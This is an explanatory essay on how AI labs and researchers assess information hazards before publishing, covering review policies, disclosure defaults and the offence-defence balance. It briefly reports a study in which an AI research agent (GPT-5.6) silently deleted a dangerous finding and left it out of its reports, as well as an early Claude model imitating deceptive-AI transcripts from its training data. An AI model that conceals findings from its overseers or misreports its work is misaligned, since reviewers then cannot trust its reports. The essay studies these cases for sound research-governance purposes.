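# Information risk assessment before releasing AI research: what it involves and how it trades off openness against harm

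## What is reviewed, and how information can do harm

In AI research, information risk assessment means asking, before a group shares a result, whether someone could use it to do harm. Depending on the answer, the group publishes the result, delays it, removes parts of it, restricts it to certain readers or withholds it. Some organisations follow a written policy for this review, while in other places the co-authors talk it over among themselves. AI researchers have borrowed from computer security, biology and nuclear engineering, which faced the problem earlier but, as the nonprofit Partnership on AI points out, have not entirely solved it.

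Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* recounts one such decision. In a project that began in late 2023, researchers used AI protein-design tools to generate altered versions of dangerous proteins such as ricin. In computer tests, the altered versions got past the screening software that DNA-synthesis companies use to check customers' orders. The team spent ten months working confidentially with those companies and others to build and distribute patches, but still had to decide whether to publish the paper. The result was dual-use, because other scientists could use it to strengthen their screening and a poisoner could use it to learn how screening fails. Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, some of whom urged full transparency and others restraint. The paper came out in *Science* in October 2025, with the sensitive data and code available only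 to applicants whom an expert committee approves.

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the redesigned proteins showed too little activity in laboratory tests, so the danger was probably smaller than the computer work suggested. Reviewers often have to decide without such laboratory results.

### How true information does harm

The central term comes from *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The word "true" excludes disinformation and error. Because the definition includes possible spread, a harmful result on a private server already counts, since someone may leak or steal it. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response is to go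 ahead as if the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of the information far outweigh it.

Bostrom's typology has more than thirty entries, including minor ones such as the spoiler hazard of learning how a film ends. Four of them cover most of the cases that arise in AI.

A data hazard is specific information that could cause harm if it spread. Bostrom's example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In AI, it might be a file of code. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), from the AI alignment company Conjecture, lists leaked code that trains neural networks faster as the first of its presumed hazards.

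An idea hazard is a general idea that can do harm without the details, because a capable reader can work them out. The standard AI example is GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI described in a 2020 paper, together with the "scaling laws" papers, which measured how much performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. OpenAI delayed publishing both, according to Shevlane's dissertation *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. Critics feared that the papers showed others how to build more powerful systems. One critic, Connor Leahy, said that 99.9% of GPT-3's damage was done the moment the paper appeared, though this figure is rhetorical. Several Chinese groups later built similar models, but nobody knows how many would have done so anyway.

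An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because an adversary has a huge number of possible avenues to explore and anyone who points at a promising one shortens the search. Conjecture therefore forbade staff from letting outsiders know that the company was even interested in a speed-up technique from the published literature. By contrast, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, now gives the public early notice of what it finds. Under a trial announced by Willis (2025), which also covers Google's AI bug-finder Big Sleep, the team names the vendor and the product within about a week of reporting a flaw but withholds the technical details. SecurityWeek's *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy* reports that the notices are expected to have no effect on attacks. This is only an expectation, but it is reasonable, because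 an attacker who hears that a large product has a flaw somewhere still has nearly all of the searching to do, whereas a hint about one technique among thousands saves a rival lab real work. Trying to keep information secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

Template hazards come from imitation. Bostrom was thinking of people who copy a bad role model, but the category applies more literally to language models, which learn from published text. When Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes behaved as though it were inside a fictional scenario from the company's own research on deceptive AI, and even named the scenario's invented chicken company. Anthropic believes the cause was about 150,000 transcripts that the researchers had released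 with their paper, which had ended up in the training data without the instructions explaining the fiction. Further training removed most of the behaviour. Anthropic now puts machine-readable markers in such transcripts so that developers can filter them out, and the markers don't inconvenience human readers.

It is less clear how much, in general, published accounts of AI misbehaviour make models trained on them misbehave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intend. Adding documents about misbehaving AI, at about 1% of the training text, raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, but the rate did not rise on questions for which the researchers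 had written no matching documents. Adding documents about well-behaved AI instead cut the rate from 45% to 9%. This is mild evidence that publishing accounts of AI misbehaviour can do harm, and rather stronger evidence that publishing good examples can offset it.

### The parts of a result

Reviewers can usually release some parts of a research project and withhold others. Partnership on AI advises researchers to consider the insight, data, model, code and user interface separately. A fuller list also includes the fact that the work succeeded and any results produced by an AI system.

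- The fact that something works. A capable group that knows an answer exists knows where to spend its effort. In March 2026 Google researchers published an improved estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break a common form of encryption, and kept the design to themselves. In its place, as Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains, they offered a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without seeing what lies behind it. Outsiders reproduced and improved the design in two months, according to PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Craig Gidney, a co-author, wrote that the team had not expected the secret to last the year.
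- The idea. It costs nothing to copy, and its author has no say in what others do with it. OpenAI could set detailed rules for the use of GPT-3, Shevlane observes, but had no control over the insight that scale works.
- The method. Authors can choose how much detail to give, but they can misjudge it. One of the scenarios that Partnership on AI warns about has a student rebuilding a withheld system from the parts that its makers thought harmless.
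- Code. Working code lowers the skill a misuser needs, and some code lowers it more than the rest. A training script for a single graphics processor is much less of a worry than one that runs easily on hundreds.
- Data. Whoever has the dataset can train a different model on it, perhaps a stronger one. Hanke and colleagues cite experiments in which biology models did worse on virus-related tasks when developers left viral sequences out of the training data, and better when someone added such data later.
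- Model weights. These are the numbers that training produces, and with them a reader has the finished tool. Nobody can recall them after release, and a developer cannot easily cut out the harmful part, because the same weights serve good and bad uses. Microsoft once released most of a chatbot called DialoGPT but left out the code that retrieves its replies. As Shevlane notes, users then either had nothing that worked or found substitute code online and had everything.
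- A result that an AI system found. Other people with a similar model may be able to find it again, which matters for the cryptographic weaknesses that AI models discovered in 2026.

When an AI agent makes a discovery, the people who ought to review it may never see it. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, gave four models the role of a research agent that had made a major discovery, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. The prompt never called the discovery dangerous, but it did mention that the agent's reports often leak to the military. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the episodes it deleted the finding and did not disclose the deletion. The other three models rarely deleted anything, and always disclosed it when they did. The scenario is artificial and the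 remark about leaks strongly encourages withholding, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary laboratory work. Still, an organisation that lets AI agents do research cannot assume that everything they find will reach a reviewer.

Some teams divide their results in this way. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people can plant material online to steer the answers of AI search engines, and briefly states what the researchers released. They published the measurements, on the grounds that defenders need them and manipulators can already buy the know-how. They withheld the templates for generating content and any tools that would directly make manipulation easier.

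### Misuse, acceleration and lost advantage

People who object to a release may fear different things. The most familiar fear is misuse, where an attacker uses the paper to cause harm. Another is acceleration, the fear that a result will speed up AI progress so much that safety research can't keep up. Bostrom calls the wider category "development hazard", meaning that progress in a field brings capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing. Conjecture wrote its policy only for acceleration and explicitly excluded damage to reputation. A third fear is lost advantage, where a rival catches up.

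Bostrom also counts a firm's lost advantage as an information hazard, under competitiveness hazards and intellectual property hazards. But the risk falls on the firm, and customers may well be better off when a competitor catches up. Only misuse and acceleration are hazards to the public, so only they can justify secrecy on the public's behalf.

The distinction matters in practice because the fears concern different readers and different parts of the work. To limit misuse, a team can often publish the finding and withhold the sequences or templates. Withholding them does little to prevent acceleration if the idea is what matters, because the readers of concern are well-funded laboratories that can write their own code. Acceleration and lost advantage, however, call for nearly the same secrecy. Any laboratory would hide a faster way to train networks to protect its lead, and a cautious one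 would also hide it for everyone's sake. A company may also argue that protecting its lead is a safety measure because the lead gives it time to be careful. That could be true, but it depends on how the company would use the time and how its rivals would behave, and a reviewer should ask for evidence on both.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists information hazards and commercial confidentiality as separate reasons for withholding information, but uses the same four levels of disclosure for both. This is convenient for the laboratory, though an outsider who finds a dataset missing cannot tell which reason applied unless someone wrote it down.

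### Research results and products

The same companies review papers and test products, and either process can end in a delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that, at the end of November 2026, Anthropic put off its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking. That delay concerned product safety, where the company wants to know what users could get the system to do, whereas a reviewer of a research result wants to know what readers could do after reading it. Nobody can take a paper back from people who have read it, but a company that serves a model over the internet can watch how people use it, change the rules and cut off abusers. Shevlane describes how OpenAI set up GPT-3 along these lines.

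The distinction is less clear when the model is itself the research output. Academics customarily upload the trained model with the paper so that others can check it, and Shevlane writes that AI systems have travelled the world this way with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", as scientific objects rather than machines that might be dangerous. Hanke and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,100 such models in biology, of which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse. Most of the developers are academics, under pressure to publish quickly and with little capacity for safety testing. If nobody asks about misuse when the paper is published, quite possibly nobody ever will. Some publication checklists now include the question. *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to check reproducibility, includes a completed checklist that covers safeguards for high-risk models and datasets, and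 answers in one sentence that there is no risk of misuse. That answer is plausible for this paper, but the checklist relies on authors to recognise a risk in their own work.

### What openness provides

Every restriction has a downside, because publication serves several purposes. It lets other people check claims and correct errors. Google kept its quantum design secret but published the code behind its proof. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm used flaws in that code to produce a "proof" of a better result than Google's, without any quantum advance. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims stood. Publication also earns researchers credit. AI laboratories hire and promote partly on published papers, so someone who holds back a finding for safety may lose credit for the discovery to a less careful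 rival. Publication also gives outsiders access to work they could not afford to do themselves. Each of the training runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip. They released the models, data and tests, so a university group that doubts their conclusions can examine the same models without paying for that computing time.

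## Who reviews a result, and at what stage

When Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* appeared in 2021, universities generally had no process for assessing whether an AI paper could help someone do harm. They had ethics boards, but those protect study participants. Some companies reviewed their papers internally but rarely published the details. A few organisations have written down who decides and when, and together their policies cover every stage of a project, from the first proposal to requests to reconsider a withheld result.

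### Before the work starts

The 2022 policy of the alignment company Conjecture is unusually detailed. When a project begins, its leader meets an "appointed infohazard coordinator", who at the time was Connor Leahy. They discuss what information the project will cover, where any of it is already written down, who knows about it and who should. Then they label the project secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. A private project may be shared with particular groups, such as the whole company or another laboratory, and a public one with anyone. Any employee can ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Work that could conceivably make AI more capable starts as secret even if nobody asks.

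The label normally covers a whole project or code repository, because people find it easier to keep one large secret than many small ones. It therefore also restricts some harmless material.

The biosecurity centre at RAND, an American research institute, starts its review even earlier, while researchers are still writing the proposal. Under its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), they fill in a form that takes less than half an hour. A team that expects no hazard can stop after the first question. Other teams describe who might misuse the information, how much harm this could cause, and what the world would lose if the work never happened or stayed restricted. Management can then halt a project that it would otherwise have approved and funded.

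Risks are easier to deal with when review happens early, because the team can still change its plans. It can pick a less sensitive dataset, or work on a defence alongside the attack. A year later the paper is finished, colleagues have seen drafts, a rival may be about to publish, and someone's next job may depend on the result. Partnership on AI expects that journals would rarely need to withhold a paper if teams dealt with the risks beforehand. A team that notices a problem late may have to withdraw its work in public. MIT, for instance, took down an image dataset and apologised after it turned out to contain derogatory slurs. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, adds that people who assess a finished project may rationalise what they have already done. Nobody in this literature measures how much effort early review saves, but it seems hard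 to dispute that it saves some.

Partnership on AI makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Researchers should report what their paper contributes and why they did the work, what its consequences might be, and how much computing power it took. The last figure tells a reviewer what an imitator would have to spend. They should also discuss consequences with colleagues as a matter of routine. To avoid the same paragraph about surveillance in every face-recognition paper, they should write about what their own result adds and cite others for the general dangers.
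- Research leaders should build review into the early stages, and should praise people who find problems in their own work. Otherwise a researcher who raises a risk may lose funding, or lose the race to publish while the paper sits in review.
- Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers judge how seriously the authors considered the consequences, and should leave any decision to withhold a paper to a separate process.

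A laboratory can also step in before there is a result to review. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. Such a ban leaves no dangerous file to steal, but it could also leave the company unaware of a weakness that somebody else's model will find. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) defended testing models' cryptographic abilities, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time. The two positions could be compatible if only a small authorised team does the testing.

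### Findings nobody planned

Early reviewers don't yet know what a project will find, so Atanda and colleagues add a second form of sixteen questions, which takes about an hour. The team on each approved project completes it within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the project's midpoint. At the end of the project, before publication, the team answers both forms again, and management compares the new answers with the old ones to catch hazards that arose during the work.

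Conjecture relies more on people speaking up, and gives its staff worked examples. Someone on a public project who suspects that an experiment might make AI more capable should take the idea privately to the project leader or the coordinator. They can set up a small secret project to find out, and make the work public if it proves harmless. If the risk is very small and the idea helps safety research, staff may discuss it normally, because a policy has to be practical. An employee who accidentally reveals something sensitive at a conference should tell the coordinator before going back to the people who heard it.

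All this assumes that a researcher can recognise a hazard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then working on the theory of how to make advanced AI safe, doubted this for its own research. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares, compared two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors by computing an upper and a lower bound for each number, doesn't speed up any computation, so its inventor could safely tell everyone about it. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares thought it very hard to know in advance which kind a new idea would be, and concluded that releases might have to wait a very long time.

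He also made a psychological argument, which counts against reviewing ideas too early. MIRI's researchers reported that they shied away from whole lines of thought when they hadn't yet worked out whether the results would be safe to share. They said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. These reports are plausible but weak evidence, because they come from people who had already chosen secrecy. They suggest reviewing projects at the start but leaving half-formed ideas alone until someone wants to share them outside the group.

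### Who may know

Conjecture restricts information even inside the company, and justifies this with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%. That falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. The calculation assumes that leaks are independent, which they may not be, but sharing information with more people is clearly riskier.

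Each secret project has an access document, which lists everyone who knows about the project and any facts they may share more widely. A member who wants to bring in somebody new asks the project leader and then tells the other members, any of whom can object. The coordinator settles objections and can veto a choice that everyone else agrees on.

Making a project more open requires more agreement than making it more secret. Every member and the coordinator must agree to move a project from secret to private, and making it public requires the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. One version of the policy suggests four possible advisers, all well-known figures in AI safety, while the other, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), names nobody. Only the coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader need to agree to make a project secret, although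 the policy warns that doing so suddenly can attract attention.

Staff on secret projects may say that they work on one but nothing more, and they shouldn't bring it up themselves. If asked directly, they should admit that a policy prevents them from discussing certain things, and explain why. Employees with no secret project may also mention that the company has some. However, the advice attached to the policy recommends that staff usually avoid implying that a secret exists and talk about other work, which means being evasive until someone asks directly.

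According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, puts new employees through live mock questioning about sensitive topics. It sorts information into six levels, and its researchers refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when both speakers know which model it is. Staff also learn not to confirm that they lack access to something, because if they usually deny having access, a refusal to comment reveals that they have it. These rules mainly protect what AI companies entrust to METR, but they would work equally well for a hazardous result. METR shares its own methods more widely and eventually publishes much of that work.

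Restricting access to a result is emotionally hard on researchers who can't talk about their work. Conjecture acknowledges this and considers making sure that nobody has only secret projects. Restricting access also leaves fewer people to review the result, since colleagues who have never heard of it can't point out that it is dangerous or already public.

### Review before submission

Once a paper is ready, someone with authority has to decide whether to release it. Wasil and colleagues propose a standing board with at least one member from each of a laboratory's technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would read the abstract first and let through any paper with no plausible link to a catastrophe. They would read the rest in full and recommend publishing, publishing with cuts or withholding, perhaps within two weeks. At the publication rates of the time (OpenAI listed 18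 papers for 2022), only three to ten decisions would have needed a full review.

Wasil and colleagues let each laboratory choose whether the board's verdict is binding. This choice matters because a reviewer who knows that the leadership is excited about a paper may expect to suffer for opposing it. Atanda and colleagues leave every decision with the centre's management. For a hazard that is especially new, severe or hard to judge, leaders can convene an "independent review entity" of internal and external experts, but it is less independent than its name suggests because it only advises them.

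Anthropic has described its procedure only in outline. In 2023 the company said that it rarely published work on AI capabilities, according to Wasil and colleagues. A reader then asked in an online discussion where the company drew the line, since safety research can also help people build stronger models. The reader's example was Hyena, a Stanford design for handling long texts with less computation, whose creators credited research on how neural networks work internally. Someone replying on Anthropic's behalf said that the company regards no field as entirely safe to publish, weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating AI, and has a formal review for difficult cases. They declined to explain what the company considers safe because they thought a detailed discussion would be irresponsible. Outsiders therefore know that a procedure existed, but not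 who ran it or how often it stopped a paper. They know slightly more about Google DeepMind, where a review committee met every two weeks.

According to Anthropic, both it and OpenAI promptly reported the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 to the US government and consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when.

Government institutes must make the same decisions about their own research. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the new body would share its findings with other countries where it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", which leaves officials much discretion. The institute has since changed its name to the AI Security Institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with selected organisations, including certain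 government agencies.

### Recording the decision and reopening it

Atanda and colleagues recommend that one official or committee make sure the forms arrive, and that the institution keep a log of projects, decisions and reasons. They also suggest publishing anonymised summaries or statistics. The reasons are the most useful part of the log. If a team withholds a method because no defence exists, and somebody later builds one, a reviewer who reads the log will see that the original reason no longer applies.

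Secrecy makes such records awkward to keep. Conjecture prefers staff to share secrets aloud rather than in writing, and treats even the list of people who know a secret as a minor security risk. A short note that gives the reason but not the method would avoid most of this problem.

A result can easily stay withheld because nobody thinks to review it again. To address this, Conjecture has project leaders update their access lists every quarter and lets anyone propose a new label at any time. Wasil and colleagues suggest that researchers write up the finding, timestamp it and store it in an encrypted private repository with their reasons for withholding it. They would publish it if another team published much the same thing, and could publish it anyway if nobody did so within a set period. The timestamp preserves their claim to the credit, so they have less reason to rush. Robert Hooke did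 something similar in the seventeenth century when he announced his law of springs as an anagram, *ceiiinosssttuv*, so that he could later prove he had it first. Someone must still judge whether the rival paper reveals as much as the stored one, which may contain details that the rival left out.

### Publish unless stopped, or withhold unless cleared

A default determines what happens when nobody makes a decision, because the reviewer is busy or unsure, or because the author never asked. If the default is to publish, the typical error is releasing a hazard unnoticed, while a default of withholding keeps harmless and useful work unpublished because clearing it is tedious. The second error is rarely noticed, since people don't complain about a paper they have never heard of.

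Suppose a group produces 100 results, two of them dangerous, and does not review 30 of the 100. On average, publishing unreviewed results by default would release 0.6 dangerous ones, while withholding them by default would hold back 29.4 harmless ones. Withholding is the better default only if one dangerous release does more damage than the loss of 49 harmless papers. Publishing a new way to make a pathogen spread surely does. Among ordinary machine-learning papers, the dangerous share is probably much lower than two in a hundred, and the harm is usually smaller.

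In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its results internal unless someone chose to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. It did this partly for fear of helping AI capabilities, but Soares also thought that the half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and that his researchers would go faster if they didn't have to explain themselves. He expected substantial drawbacks: more difficulty in recruiting and raising money, less feedback, less help to researchers elsewhere, and the bother of keeping secrets. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the move in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) because it would at least generate data about the consequences.

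According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares wrote at the end of 2020 that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy contributed to the failure, because it also hid most of the work. The 2024 update puts policy and public communication ahead of research and doesn't mention the 2018 rule of keeping research private by default. The MIRI Technical Governance Team published openly in 2025 and 2026, including work on how to detect illicit AI training. MIRI may never have formally dropped the rule, but the rule no longer describes much of what the organisation does.

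It is also unclear whether the other older policies are still in force. Both versions of Conjecture's policy date from July 2022, and Anthropic's description is from 2023, so they are better evidence of what a laboratory can write down than of how either company works in late 2026. Apollo Research, an AI-testing group, still withholds by default. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), every project starts at the most restricted level, and lowering that level requires justification.

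Leahy defended Conjecture's default by arguing that it makes each release deliberate. This is a good argument for making somebody decide, but a deadline can also do that. Atanda and colleagues require a final form from every project, including those with nothing to report, so fewer results are left to the default. A laboratory can also set different defaults for different subjects, which seems better than one rule for everything. Conjecture did this when it made potential capabilities work secret from the start.

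### When several groups hold the same result

Often several organisations have the same finding, and a careful decision by each can still lead to a bad outcome. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

Suppose ten groups each hold a result that would do more harm than good if published. Each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the result safe, and any group that judges it safe publishes it. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With two groups it would be 19%, and with twenty, 88%. To reduce the risk for ten groups to 10%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 1%.

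The calculation assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same false assumption, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the risk would be only 10%. Real groups read the same papers and talk to the same people, so the true risk is probably between 10% and the calculated figure. But real groups are not equally careful. Wasil and colleagues point out that even if nine developers in ten are highly safety-conscious, the tenth may still go ahead.

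A group that wants to publish should therefore consult an outsider first, preferably one who doesn't share its assumptions. Suppose each of the ten groups needed the agreement of its own outside reviewer, who errs just as often but independently. A harmful result would then be released only if a group and its reviewer were both wrong, and the chance of a harmful release would drop from 65% to just under 10%. If the ten groups instead voted and followed the majority, the chance would be about 1 in 7,000, though that figure depends heavily on the groups' errors being independent.

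Groups often can't consult each other, because they don't know who else has the result and can't ask without revealing it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise groups in this position to be slower to act alone than their own judgement suggests. If a result looks easy to find and nobody has published it, that is also some evidence against publishing, since several people may have found it and decided not to publish it, though it is also possible that nobody looked.

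Each additional adviser might also leak the result. On Conjecture's middle assumption, that each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that five advisers all keep it is 77%. One or two well-chosen advisers may be better than a large panel, and an adviser shared by every group that has the result is better still. Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, and both consulted the US government, which could then see that more than one laboratory had such findings. But as Anthropic notes, there are also laboratories outside the US, and a group elsewhere may never consult the US government.

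The effect is reversed when any single reviewer can block a release, because the most cautious reviewer then decides for everyone. If ten reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a harmless, useful result dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 65%. Conjecture's rule that every project member must agree before publication gives each member this veto. With five members and the same error rate, a harmless result would be blocked 41% of the time before the outside advisers had seen it.

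Adding people to a review therefore helps or hurts depending on what each can do alone. One remedy for the veto problem is to let any reviewer delay a release and demand an answer, but leave the final decision to a majority or a named person. Some bias towards the veto is still reasonable because, as Wasil and colleagues observe, a laboratory can later publish a result it withheld but can't withdraw one it has published. The option to publish later only helps if somebody reopens the question, and the outsiders who would gain most from a withheld result usually don't know it exists.

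## Estimating what publication adds to harm and to defence

When a reviewer suspects that a paper could help attackers, the next step is to estimate how much it would help them and compare that with how much it would help defenders. This is easier if the reviewer takes the questions in order: who could misuse the result, what those people currently lack, whether the paper supplies it, who could use the paper for defence, and whether a repair exists and can reach everyone who needs it. Sometimes the first few answers are enough to make a decision. If the paper gives potential attackers nothing they lack, the reviewer can clear it without knowing much about defences.

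Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine these questions in detail for AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. In international relations, "offence-defence balance" means the relative ease of attacking and defending. They apply the term to a piece of knowledge and ask whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

### What attackers gain

Some attackers would get the knowledge without the paper, so a reviewer needs to estimate the paper's counterfactual effect, which is the difference publication makes to what people know or do. How likely an attacker is to make the discovery independently depends on who has the expertise and equipment. In some fields, only scientists who would never misuse the work could do it, while in others the likely attackers include some of the world's best researchers. Attackers also learn from each other, so one who makes the discovery can pass the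 method on to many others.

Researchers often argue that if they don't publish, another group soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe think a reviewer should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Their rule stops ten groups from each publishing because the other nine are about to. But the rule does harm if a rival who doesn't follow it really is about to publish, because withholding then leaves defenders uninformed without stopping any attacker. It seems better to estimate the effects of publication both with and without the rival, and to be suspicious of a release that looks safe only when the estimate includes the rival.

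For AI models trained on biological data, Hanke and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask whether the new model would do more than openly available models can, and whether its sensitive training data is public. The answers help reviewers estimate how much publication would add to the risk. A model trained on exclusive data adds more, because other developers can't easily train an equivalent.

Even a new result helps attackers only if they come across the paper, understand it and can act on it. The paper may contain everything they need, or they may still have to invest heavily in equipment and further knowledge. Defensive work can also help attackers, since they can study a detection system's design to learn what to avoid.

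The readers who gain most are therefore in the middle, skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on what is released. A new insight mainly helps strong groups that had not quite reached it. Code matters more to weaker groups, because strong ones can rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights matter most to people who can't afford to train the model. Since 2020, AI coding tools have probably brought less skilled people into the zone, because someone who can't program can now ask a model to implement a paper. They may also have moved some of the more skilled people out of it, because more people could now find the result without the paper.

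A reviewer must also consider what others will build on the work. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, one objection was that nobody could control the model's text well enough to automate propaganda. Other researchers soon built models that were easier to control. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend assessing the whole family of methods that is likely to follow. This is sensible, but it could be used to argue against publishing nearly anything, so a reviewer who relies on a future improvement should at least name it.

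### What defenders gain

A paper can give defenders an idea they can use or alert them to a danger. It helps less if they would have found the idea or noticed the danger anyway. An alert helps most when a system has many hidden weaknesses and the paper identifies one of them. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, defenders hardly need the alert. In some AI cases, the defender is a large platform company with many AI researchers, such as Facebook. Shevlane and Dafoe think such a company would be more likely than any attacker to make the discovery itself, in which case it gains little from the paper.

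A reviewer should then ask how many more people would work on a solution after publication, and whether a good one is possible. Defenders can remove a superficial flaw more easily than one that is part of the basic design. If they can detect an attack, they may be able to stop or deter it, although some attacks are powerful enough to overwhelm any defence.

Repairs also have to reach everyone affected. A website's owner can fix it for every visitor at once, but a locksmith has to fix each faulty lock. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

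Nuclear engineering is further still from the case of the website. Shevlane and Dafoe consider what would have happened if scientists had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities and hardly better able to protect their own, since the blueprint for a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker. (They acknowledge that the threat of retaliation complicates this.)

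The balance matters more when the potential damage is greater. A flaw in Facebook deserves more attention than one in a small website, whether publication would help or hurt. Reviewers can ask the same questions about accidents by considering careless users instead of attackers. In that case, the developers may also be able to fix the technology before they release it.

### Whether the habits of software security suit AI

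In 2019 both sides of the argument over GPT-2 borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics argued, as advocates of openness in security do, that attackers would build their own models anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy was poor protection. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that delays in security are often only about a month.

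Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments depend on facts about software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well know of one already. Misuse of AI more often exploits how people deal with each other. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to. Warning the public to trust less of what it reads has a similar problem, because people may stop believing true information too.

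Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that software for detecting AI output, a commonly proposed defence, will be enough. They cite Grover, a model built at the University of Washington to generate fake news for research. After a detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. Even a good detector may be impractical. Catching imitated voices, for example, would mean monitoring telephone calls and putting up with false alarms about ordinary conversations.

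They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reason from examples and do not count cases, so their conclusion supports looking at each paper closely but gives no rate that a reviewer could apply.

Later work suggests that the target of an attack matters more than whether the research is about AI. Microsoft's protein project was AI research, but the fix was a software patch, which Shevlane and Dafoe associate with computer security. According to the US National Academies, Microsoft and the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience adapted cybersecurity tools for the purpose. The imitated voice is the opposite case, because it uses a digital technique to exploit a social weakness.

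Organisations have been slower to repair software than the 2020 argument suggests. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes the telecoms company's annual report on security breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations and looked at flaws that the US government lists as already under attack. The organisations had fully repaired only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The data comes from before the recent surge in AI-assisted research on software flaws, so AI does not explain the decline.

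### How fast attackers use published material

Some of the best recent data on what happens after publication comes from CrowdStrike, a security company that monitors its customers' computers for intrusions. For many security flaws, someone publishes a "proof of concept", which is code that demonstrates the attack. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), 88% of the exploitation of such flaws that the company observed from January to June 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's release.

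The 88% figure excludes flaws that nobody attacked, so it is not the share of published exploits that attackers use. A few very popular flaws could also account for much of it. CrowdStrike sells protection against fast attacks, although that is no reason to think it miscounted. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, confirmed exploitation of 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Researchers disclose many thousands of serious flaws a year, so attackers ignore most of them, but they exploit the ones they want very quickly.

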